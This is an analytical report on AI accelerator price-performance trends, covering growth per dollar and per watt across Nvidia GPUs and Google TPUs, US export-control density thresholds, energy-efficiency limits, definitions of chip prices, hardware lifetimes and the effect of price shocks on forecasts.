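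Buyers now get 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar as they did with the P100, which was itself made on a process newer than 28 nanometers. But this doesn't settle whether the cost of making a transistor has stalled, because a GPU's price also covers memory, packaging and the seller's profit. The evidence for a stall consists mostly of conference slides and a consultant's forecast. It supports a roughly flat trend better than a steady rise, and it is too thin to give an exact rate.

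Even if the cost per transistor stopped falling, price-performance could still grow, since the whole 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 came after the 28-nanometer node. Future gains would have to come from more operations per transistor, lower markups or cheaper memory. The table below shows what this implies for the next ten years if markups stay constant and other costs follow the cost of transistors. The traditional case assumes that the cost per transistor falls by 30% every two years.

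| Growth in operations per transistor | If cost per transistor is flat | If cost falls in the traditional way |
|---|---|---|
| 31% a year (P100 to B200) | 31% a year, 14-fold in ten years | 56% a year, 86-fold |
| 9% a year (V100 to B200) | 9% a year, 2.4-fold in ten years | 31% a year, 14-fold |

Starting the series one year earlier, before tensor cores, makes a sixfold difference after ten years, as much as the entire dispute about transistor costs. The lower-left case is the main concern for anyone extrapolating price-performance at 40% or 50% a year, though it is probably too pessimistic for developers who have not yet moved to narrower formats.

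### Performance density in US export rules

Dividing by area avoids the problem of counting dies, because two dies have twice the area of one. The US government uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters, to decide which chips a company needs a license to export. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 6.04.

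The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept nearly all of their computing power. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the bandwidth test with one based on performance density. The law firm Shearman & Sterling's *US Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* explains that density tracks how much computing power a whole wafer can yield, regardless of how the maker divides it into chips.

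Without a density test, a maker could avoid the TPP limit of 4,800 by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of only 3,960, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each part would still have the H100's performance density of 19.5, which would keep it in the rules' strictest category because that category includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that this density threshold is just below the A100's 6.04.

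The rules also require exporters to calculate both TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to a circuit board, according to the *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. A chipmaker therefore can't avoid the TPP limit by putting several small dies in one package, or several packages on one board.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives chip factories a simpler warning sign based on transistor count. An order from certain countries or companies is a red flag if the chip has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The A100 has slightly more than 50 billion transistors, while the V100 has far fewer.

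Chipmakers can meet a density limit by slowing down a large die. Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for export, uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 but has only about 15% of its total processing performance (TPP). The H20's TPP of roughly 2,370 and density of 2.9 TPP per square millimeter are just below the thresholds of a second category. A chip of that density enters the category at a TPP of 2,400, and a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 enters it at a density of 3.2.

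Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with the best one that Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Under the rules as of early 2025, these were the B300 and the H20, and the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP. In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow exports of the H200 to approved customers, which cut the gap to 3.54-fold. Per dollar, the gap was 5.16-fold with the H20 and 2.57-fold with the H200. The per-dollar gaps are smaller because the B300 costs more. These figures imply that its price is about 4.6 times that of an H20 and 1.4 times that of an H200.

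The size of the gap between the B300 and the Hopper chips depends on the normalization. Measuring per die instead of per chip halves it, because the B300 has two dies and each Hopper chip has one. The B300's TPP is also about a third lower at 8 bits than at 4.

| B300 compared with | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per package | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| TPP per die | 11.8 | 1.77 |
| TPP per package, at 8 bits | 15.2 | 2.27 |
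| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 |

The per-package gap matters most when the number of chips is limited, for example by a quota or by space in a data center. For a buyer limited only by budget, the per-dollar gap matters most. The per-die gap shows how far ahead the newer silicon is, and at 8-bit precision it is only 14% for the H200.

The 2.57 figure may be too low for buyers in China. The United States takes 25% of the value of H200 sales there, and JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% tariff on chips in narrow performance ranges that include the H200. If the seller passed one of these charges on to buyers in full, the gap per dollar would rise to 3.2.

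The rules have changed twice since the H200 decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Density doesn't affect whether a chip qualifies for this review, but it still helps determine whether the chip needs a license at all. Shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The 3.54-fold gap therefore concerns chips that a company may apply to export in limited numbers, with no guarantee of approval.

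In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the January 2025 framework, which the government had never enforced. The rescission left the 2023 density limit of 5.92 in place, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the density thresholds among the main changes.

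The November rule also sets a threshold for whole data centers. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one. Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 214 B300s.

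## Per watt and per dollar on the same chips

Growth per dollar and growth per watt are easiest to compare when both series cover the same chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends in speed, price, power and memory bandwidth to one set of Nvidia GPUs, so the difference between growth per dollar and growth per watt comes almost entirely from the denominator.

### Four growth rates from 102 GPUs

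The set contains 102 Nvidia data center GPU models, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and excludes gaming and desktop cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds, launch prices in launch-year dollars, and thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that a chip's cooling system must be able to remove. Their log-linear fits weight every model equally, regardless of how many units Nvidia sold.

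| Quantity, all GPUs | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed per chip | 62.3% | 1.4 | 127 |
| Speed per watt of TDP | about 55% | 1.6 | 81 |
| Speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 | 31 |
| Speed per unit of memory bandwidth | 32.5% | 2.5 | 17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| TDP | 4.6% | 15 | 1.6 |

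After ten years, a forecast based on speed per chip shows four times as much progress as one based on speed per dollar.

The per-watt rate comes from the ratio rule (1.623 / 1.046 = 1.55). The same rule gives 32.4% for speed per unit of bandwidth, which matches the separate fit apart from rounding. For speed per dollar it gives 41.4%, slightly more than the fitted 40.8%. The per-dollar figures differ because the speed and per-dollar trends cover different sets of chips: Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. Nvidia seldom publishes a retail price for its top data center products, and large buyers negotiate their own.

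The trends also differ in how well they describe individual chips. Time accounts for 91% of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale), 54% of the variation in price and only 16% of the variation in TDP. A standard expansion card can draw about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have a TDP between 200 and 300 watts. The TDP growth rate of 4.6% a year therefore poorly describes Nvidia's flagships, whose TDP rose from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300.

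When speed per unit of bandwidth rises, a chip must do more calculations with each number it fetches from memory to keep its circuits from sitting idle, so a rise in this ratio, unlike the others, isn't a gain in efficiency. For work limited by memory, the relevant trend is bandwidth itself. Bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, or about 2.1-fold per decade, while speed per dollar grew 31-fold per decade.

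### Whether the best GPUs are pulling ahead

Del Sozzo and colleagues ran the same fits on 18 top GPUs, one per year. Each was that year's fastest GPU with a published price, measured by average speed across 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

| Growth per year | Best GPU of each year | All GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Speed per watt | 55.4% | about 55% |
| Speed per dollar | about 37.5% | 40.8% |
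| Speed per unit of bandwidth | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| TDP | 8.6% | 4.6% |

The best GPUs are improving faster than GPUs as a whole in speed per chip, at the same pace in speed per watt, and more slowly in speed per dollar. If these trends continued for ten years, the best GPUs' speed relative to the whole group would rise 47% per chip and fall 21% per dollar.

This happens because flagship prices rise so quickly. On a logarithmic scale, the speed of the best GPUs grows 0.039 a year faster than the group's, but their price grows 0.067 faster. Their TDP grows 0.038 faster, so their speed per watt improves at almost the same rate as the group's.

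The reversal is less certain than the difference in price growth. Standard regression formulas, applied to the study's sample sizes and goodness of fit, give rough 90% confidence intervals. Growth in speed per chip is 63–74% for the best GPUs and 58–66% for all GPUs, and growth in speed per dollar is 32–43% and 38–44%. The intervals overlap in both cases, but not for price growth, where they are 21–25% and 12–18%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that flagships have become more expensive relative to the rest of Nvidia's range, but their lag in speed per dollar could be an accident of which chips had published prices.

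A forecast based on "the best available chip" will show faster progress than the whole product line if it measures performance per chip, and probably slower progress if it measures performance per dollar.

### What "per watt" measures

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as operations per joule:

(operations / second) / (joules / second) = operations / joule

Energy per operation is the reciprocal of operations per joule. An H100 has a peak of about 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. When operations per joule grow by 55% a year, energy per operation falls by 35% a year, since 1 / 1.55 = 0.65.

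These figures combine a peak speed with a power rating, and chips usually reach neither in practice. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyzed measurements from eight-H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Even during heavy training, the servers drew no more than 76% of that rating on average. Estimates of training energy based on the rating were off by 27–37%, compared with 11.4% for a model based on the number of operations.

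Average draw also differs from momentary peaks. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) cite a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for the same type of server, 18% below its rating. In their own tests, they sampled power ten times a second with Nvidia's monitoring software, which has an error of about 5%. A single chip can briefly exceed its TDP, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that TDP is about two-thirds of a processor's maximum draw.

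If chips always drew the same fraction of their TDP, using TDP instead of actual power draw would change the level of a per-watt series but not its growth rate. A changing fraction would distort the trend. For example, if chips drew 60% of their TDP at the start of a decade and 90% at the end, growth of 55% a year per watt of TDP would be only 49% a year per watt actually used.

The boundary of the measurement also matters, because a GPU needs other equipment around it. Epoch AI estimated the power of each layer of a data center at peak operation, mostly from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems:

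| What the watts cover | Watts per watt of GPU power | Trillion FLOP/s per watt, if the GPU alone reaches 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Whole server | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| All computing equipment | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Whole facility | 2.44 | 0.57 |

The last step uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment. The difference between the two is mostly cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4, while *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.145 for American AI facilities in 2024. Epoch AI's figure is for peak load, which determines how large a grid connection a site needs. The report's figure is for energy over a whole year, which determines the site's electricity bill. The facility uses 2.44 watts per watt of GPU power with a PUE of 1.4, and 2.0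 watts with a PUE of 1.145.

Better cooling can't add much to the long-run trend. PUE can't fall below 1, so an AI facility that starts at 1.145 can gain at most 14.5% in computing per watt this way, about as much as chips gain in four months when they improve 55% a year.

Energy per useful operation depends on how busy the servers are, too. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capacity, that inference servers will run at 20% in 2030, and that idle servers draw 20% of their rated power. If active servers draw 76% of their rating, as in the H100 measurements, average power is

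training: 0.80 × 76% + 0.20 × 20% = 65% of the rating

inference: 0.20 × 76% + 0.80 × 20% = 31% of the rating

The inference server does a quarter of the work but draws almost half the power, so each operation takes 1.9 times as much energy on the same hardware. The utilization figures are based on conversations with industry experts because little measured data exists.

Moving data can take far more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and a memory access about 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, enough for more than 500 operations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that peak operations per watt don't predict the energy that a real inference workload needs. A forecast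 of electricity use should therefore start from measured energy per task where such data exist.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate is 40% a year

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and Google's TPUs doubled every two years. At 40% a year, efficiency grows 29-fold in a decade, compared with 81-fold at the MIT rate.

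The two groups studied different chips, but tensor cores may explain most of the difference. As with speed per chip, the one-time gain from switching to them steepens the pooled MIT trend. A 3.4-fold jump near the middle of the 18 years is enough to turn 40% a year into 55%:

ln 1.40 + 1.5 × ln 3.4 / 18 = 0.438 = ln 1.55

On Nvidia's V100, the tensor cores do 16-bit arithmetic 3.9 times as fast as the ordinary cores. The chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the same either way, so performance per watt of TDP is also 3.9 times as high.

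Google's TPUs provide a check because every TPU built for training, beginning with TPU v2 in 2017, has had dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak performance per watt of TDP rose 29.3-fold between TPU v2 and Ironwood, the 2025 model, or 53% a year. That is close to the MIT figure, but the comparison uses 16-bit speed for TPU v2 and 8-bit speed for Ironwood, which is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. With 16-bit speeds for both, the gain is 14.7-fold, or 40% a year.

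Neither company's progress was smooth. Google's efficiency rose only 6% in total between its 2021 and 2023 models, then 2.8-fold at 16 bits by 2025. Nvidia's recent growth rate depends heavily on the number format. Between the H100 of 2022 and the B300 of 2025, 8-bit speed rose 2.3-fold while TDP rose from 700 to 1,100 watts, so speed per watt grew just 13% a year. If the B300 runs at 4 bits and the H100 at 8, the growth rate is 65% a year.

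For a forecast with a fixed number format, 40% a year is a better starting point than 55%, because the switch to tensor cores won't happen again. Even 40% would be optimistic if Nvidia's next generations resemble its last one. A comparison of two chips is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it shows how much of the latest gain came from number formats with fewer bits.

### When power is the limit

Jouppi and colleagues write that Google now prioritizes performance per watt over performance per unit of total cost, because power for new data centers has become hard to secure. They acknowledge that their efficiency figures use thermal design power (TDP), although Google engineers have recommended measuring average power on real work.

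Demand for power is growing quickly. In Smith and colleagues' main projection, American data centers use 649 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 192 in 2024. That would require 148 gigawatts of grid connections if sites use half their connection capacity on average, as they are thought to now. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

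At a site whose power connection can't grow, computing capacity can increase only as fast as performance per watt. Replacing all the chips after five years would give 5.4 times as much computing if performance per watt improves 40% a year, and about nine times if it improves 55%. The price of chips affects whether the replacement is worthwhile, but not how much computing the site can support.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that American power supply will probably keep up with demand. Electricity costs little compared with AI hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power, even if they have to generate it themselves. When grid connections delayed construction, developers installed gas turbines on site. xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

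A rough calculation supports the point about cost. An H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, and adding its share of the power used by the server and building roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. Running continuously at that level for 3.9 years would use about 48,000 kilowatt-hours. At 15 to 20 cents each, roughly the range of average US prices since 2000, adjusted for inflation, the electricity would cost $7,200 to $9,600, compared with $34,000 for the chip. Halving the electricity use would save less than $5,000, while halving the chip's price would save $17,000.

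The MIT trends suggest that electricity's share of the cost of computing is shrinking, because energy per operation falls 35% a year while the purchase cost per operation falls 29%. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer that hardware purchases increasingly dominate the lifetime cost, though they say it would be useful to confirm this.

Power therefore matters to AI developers much more because it is scarce than because it is expensive. A per-watt trend suits questions about a particular site, or about the next few years, while grid connections are slow to arrive. Over a longer period, companies can build power plants, so electricity becomes one more cost and performance per dollar is usually the better guide.

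### How far efficiency can rise

Growth in energy efficiency has slowed before. Koomey's law is the observation that computers' operations per joule double at a regular interval. According to Ho and colleagues, the interval was 1.5 years (59% growth a year) from 1946 to 2000 and has been 2.7 years (29% a year) since. A forecaster who extended the older trend from 2000 to 2020 would have overestimated efficiency by a factor of about 60.

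Physics also sets a limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Practical transistors need roughly 10 to 100 times as much to store a bit reliably, and each operation involves many transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that an ideal 4-bit operation would switch between 30 and 3,000 of them:

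operations per joule = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per operation)

Their ranges for the two factors give between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule. Wires lower the ceiling further, because a chip must charge them to send signals. The energy this takes depends on the wires' length, the square of the voltage, and the capacitance per centimeter, which has barely improved in one or two decades.

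Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's chips, after combining the effects of transistors, wires and leakage current. They describe this as about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Comparing the H100 with the ceiling requires a conversion between number formats, because the H100 had no 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 can be compared directly, and its listed 4-bit speed and TDP give 1.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 1/370 of the ceiling.

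At 40% growth a year, chips would reach the ceiling about 18 years after the B300, around 2043. Ho and colleagues aimed to estimate the ceiling only to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size would move the date to 2036 if the true ceiling is lower or 2049 if it is higher. Growth would probably slow well before then, as improvements became harder to find. Using lower-precision numbers would not raise the ceiling much, since the estimate already assumes 4-bit arithmetic.

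Reversible computing, which recovers most of a circuit's electrical energy instead of releasing it as heat, could get past this limit. But it would require a substantial redesign of today's chips, and Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate. The limit doesn't apply directly to operations per dollar, which could keep rising if chips became cheaper to make, until electricity was most of the cost.

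## Which price goes under "per dollar"

Operations per dollar depend on which price or cost an analyst uses. Published estimates of the H100's price run from about $20,000 to $40,000, and some analyses use the cost of making, renting or running a chip instead of its purchase price. Mixing these in one series can create a gap between two chips, or a trend over time, that has nothing to do with the hardware.

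### Five prices

A launch list price is what a maker announces when it releases a product. A transaction price is what a buyer actually pays, including any discount or shortage markup. A procurement price is what companies that design chips for their own data centers, such as Google and Amazon, pay the partners that supply those chips. A rental price is what a customer pays for an hour's use of a chip in someone else's data center. Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the sum of what the owner pays for the chip, the rest of the server, the network, the building, electricity and upkeep.

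The purchase prices below come from Epoch AI's research on chip sales, and the total cost comes from its model of a large American data center. The rental price is what the AI developer Anthropic pays Google, as estimated in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025).

| Price | Example |
|---|---|
| Launch list price | $199,000 for a DGX A100 server, or $25,000 for each of its eight GPUs |
| Transaction price | About $25,000 for an H100 |
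| Procurement price | About $4,100 for Google's TPU v6e |
| Rental price | $1.60 an hour for Google's TPU v7 |
| Total cost of ownership | $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment |

Even two purchase prices may cover different equipment. An A100 on its own sold for around $10,000 in 2023, much less than its share of the server's list price. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's TPP. If an analyst prices both chips at $25,000, performance per dollar rose 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100. If the A100 is priced at $10,000, it rose only 1.3-fold. The first comparison uses the price of an A100 inside a server and that of a bare H100, while the second uses a price from late in the A100's product life.

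### Chips with no official price

The DGX A100, from 2020, may have been Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price of a top chip "more of a theoretical economic notion" because big buyers negotiate bulk deals that can include custom features. They approximated the B300's price from the price of a larger system containing it. A third of their GPUs lack a price, and if those were unusually good or bad value for their time, the fitted per-dollar growth rate is inaccurate.

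Analysts can also estimate the price from revenue. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which suggests a price closer to $30,000. Rounding could explain part of the difference, as could server parts that Nvidia counts in the same revenue. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI puts the average price between $22,000 and $30,000, a range that can change performance per dollar by up to 36%.

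Epoch AI's price-performance series uses an H100 price of $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. That decline alone raises its performance per dollar by 15% in two years. Most other chips keep a single price throughout, so the series misses any later discounts on them.

### How profit margins enter the price

Gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after the cost of producing it:

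price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $4,000 at a 75% margin. The price rises by 60%, and performance per dollar falls by 37.5%, although the chip and its production cost are the same.

A change in the seller's margin can therefore affect the measured growth rate. Suppose performance per dollar of production cost grows 40% a year while the margin rises from 60% to 75% over five years. Prices then rise about 10% a year relative to production cost, so performance per dollar of purchase price grows only 27% a year. Once the margin stops rising, that growth returns to 40%, which looks like an acceleration on a price-performance chart.

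When gross margins are high, a small change in the margin has a large effect on price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and that Nvidia's gross margin is 75–80%. The lower margin implies a price of $25,600 and the higher one $32,000, a 25% difference. Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024, which would mean a margin of 79–84% on the same production cost. The margin also multiplies the cost of added parts. The H200's larger memory adds about $1,000 to the production cost of an H100, which would raise the price by about $4,000 at a 75% margin.

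A high margin also leaves room for a one-time gain. If a seller with a 75% margin cut its price to production cost, performance per dollar would rise fourfold, about as much as in four years of 40% annual growth. A forecaster who expects competition to lower Nvidia's margin should add that gain separately, with a limit, rather than raise the long-run growth rate.

### Chips that companies make for themselves

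Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which completes the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays about $4,100 for it. In Epoch AI's price-performance series, which uses this procurement price, the v6e delivered 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025. The H100's price was $26,000, so the v6e's relative speed must be

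5.88 × 4,100 / 26,000 = 0.93

The v6e is slightly slower than the H100, so its whole advantage comes from price. Amazon's Trainium2 is similar. It costs Amazon about $4,000 and has two-thirds of the H100's speed, which makes it 4.4 times as cost-effective.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this method favors Google's and Amazon's chips, because Nvidia's prices include the chip designer's profit and theirs don't. The procurement price also leaves out what Google spends on its own chip designers, whereas Nvidia has to recover its design costs from its customers. Procurement price is still the right choice for forecasting how much computing Google can afford, but not how much a developer that has to buy from Google can afford.

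The implied price of a TPU is an estimate that depends on an assumed profit margin. In January 2026, Epoch AI lowered its range for Broadcom's 2023 margin on TPUs from 65–75% to 55–70%. Moving from the old midpoint to the new one lowers the implied price by 20% and raises performance per dollar by 25%.

Outsiders can now buy TPUs as well as rent them (Ghoshal 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Google first included these sales in its cloud revenue for the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that they were "a meaningful contributor" to growth by the third quarter. Customers buy a whole system with networking, storage and software, so we can't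 read a price per chip directly from Google's revenue.

One large deal gives a rough idea. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic agreed to pay about $10 billion for 400,000 TPU v7 chips in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. Google pays about $12,000 for the chip alone. The v7 has about 10% less peak speed than Nvidia's GB200, which makes the two easy to compare at each kind of price:

| Cost per chip | TPU v7 | GB200 | TPU's peak speed per dollar, relative to the GB200 |
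|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | $5,050 | $6,400 | 1.1 |
| What the cloud company pays for the chip | $12,000 | $37,000 | 2.8 |
| What a buyer pays for a finished rack | $25,000 | $46,500 | 1.7 |
| TCO when Google uses the TPU itself | 44% lower | – | 1.6 |
| Hourly cost when a customer rents the TPU | up to 30% lower | – | up to 1.3 |

The dollar figures are midpoints of estimated ranges, except for the TPU's prices to Google and Anthropic and the B200's production cost, which stands in for the GB200's. The two chips are nearly equal per dollar of production cost. The 2.8-fold advantage appears only when the price Google pays its supplier is compared with the price Nvidia charges its customers.

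The same pattern appears in measured performance. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran an open language model in 8-bit arithmetic on the TPU v7 and on Nvidia's chips. With settings that favored total output over quick responses, the TPU produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour. At an outside buyer's cost, about $1.21 as inferred from the results, the advantage was 50.4%. That advantage fell to about 23% when each user received 100 tokens a second. Nvidia still leads in 4-bit work because the TPU v7 has no 4-bit arithmetic.

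Google's chip sales to other companies will make Epoch AI's series harder to interpret. The series, which ends in 2025, prices each chip at the cost to its main owner and does not yet include these sales. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc expects Google to earn a 30% gross margin on them. If that margin applied to the v7 alone, outside buyers would pay about $17,100 for a chip that costs Google $12,000. If half of all v7s went to those buyers, the average price would be about $14,600, and the v7's measured performance per dollar would drop 18% even though the chip had not changed. Separate series for companies that supply themselves and for everyone else would avoid this false decline.

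### Operations per dollar over a chip's life

The total work a dollar buys also depends on how long and how hard the chip runs. An H100 that costs $30,000, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and averages 40% of that speed for four years (126 million seconds) performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 1.26 × 10^8 / 30,000 = 1.7 × 10^18

operations per dollar. Six years of service raise the result to 2.5 × 10^18. But 40% is fairly optimistic for Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues suggest 30% as a rule of thumb for training, which lowers the four-year figure to 1.2 × 10^18.

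Electricity adds to the bottom of the fraction. An eight-H100 server has a rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI's data center model assumes that equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average, that the building adds 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The average draw per GPU is then 1.03 kilowatts, and four years of electricity cost about $3,000. (Running at full power and paying 15 to 20 cents would more than double the bill.)

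The rest of the server costs more than the electricity. In a 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites, a complete H100 server cost 38% more than its eight GPUs, which would add $11,400 to the price of a $30,000 chip.

| What the dollars cover | FLOP per dollar, four years | FLOP per dollar, six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.7 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^18 |
| Chip and electricity | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
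| Complete server and electricity | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^18 |

The cost is higher still for a full data center. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year on the model's assumptions, or 7% of the total. If servers had the same 60% share at a site full of H100s, each GPU would cost about $69,000, including its share of the data center's costs, and the four-year figure would fall to 0.7 × 10^18.

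A forecaster who multiplies a company's whole data center budget by the chip-only figure for compute per dollar would therefore overestimate the company's compute by a factor of 2.3. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that error shifts a milestone's forecast date by only about six months, but the shift is much larger once spending levels off.

### How long chips stay in service

Estimates of a chip's useful life differ by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips likely last three to six years, while Patel and colleagues put the useful and economic life of a GPU cluster at four to five years.

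The companies that own the chips also publish estimates of how long they expect to use them, in the form of depreciation periods. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over those years. A $30,000 GPU adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over three years, or $5,000 a year over six. The longer period raises early reported profits without changing the cash spent. Companies therefore have a reason to choose long periods, and analysts who use those periods may overestimate how long chips stay in service. Epoch AI bases its server lifetimes partly on such disclosures.

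In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, so the longer life gives 1.9 times as much computing per dollar. This is less than the 2.3 times that comes from dividing the purchase price by the number of years, because the longer life doesn't reduce the annual cost of buildings and electricity, and because the money tied up in the equipment has a financing cost. To include the financing cost, the model multiplies the price of a server by 0.24 to get its annual cost, which is equivalent to spreading the price over 4.2 years without interest.

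The argument for a long life is that old chips are cheap to run. An H100 uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour on the assumptions above, so an owner who has already paid for it gains by running it as long as its work earns more than electricity and upkeep cost. This argument is weaker at a site with no spare power, where every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use more efficiently. A B300 does about 1.45 times as much 8-bit work per watt of TDP as an H100, a modest gain for buying new hardware. An owner who can switch from 8-bit to 4-bit work gets 4.5 times as much per watt, which makes early replacement much more attractive.

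Contract lengths are some evidence for the middle of the range. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in September 2026 that five-year commitments make up most of the value of its infrastructure contracts (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). Customers evidently expect to pay for computing that far ahead, though not necessarily on the same chips. Kurian also said that Google's AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years, and that its own chips do so in half the time GPUs take. If so, Google would recover its money even if the chips lasted only three years, but that doesn't show they will last six.

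For most forecasts, it is reasonable to assume that hardware lasts four or five years, and to test the result with three and six. The assumed life should be the same for every generation. If an analyst raised it from four years to six over a decade, operations per dollar would appear to grow about 4% a year faster.

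## What price shocks do to a trend

In October 2025, a company could rent an H100 for a year at about $1.70 an hour. By March 2026 the rate was $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A dollar therefore bought 28% less computing on the same chip. A forecaster who adds such a year to a price-performance series has to judge whether the higher price will last. Depending on that judgment, the same low data point can imply no delay, a delay of about a year, or much slower progress for a decade.

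### A shift, a hump or a change of slope

Suppose performance per dollar has been growing 40% a year, and in year 3 the price jumps to 57% above its expected path. If the price stays that far above the path, the series has a lasting shift in level. If the price returns to the path a year later, the shock was a temporary hump. With a change of slope, growth itself slows from then on, to 20% a year in the table below.

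| Performance per dollar | No shock | Lasting shift | Temporary hump | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 3 | 40% | −11% | −11% | 20% |
| Growth in year 4 | 40% | 40% | 120% | 20% |
| Growth in year 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Total gain by year 5 | 5.4-fold | 3.4-fold | 5.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
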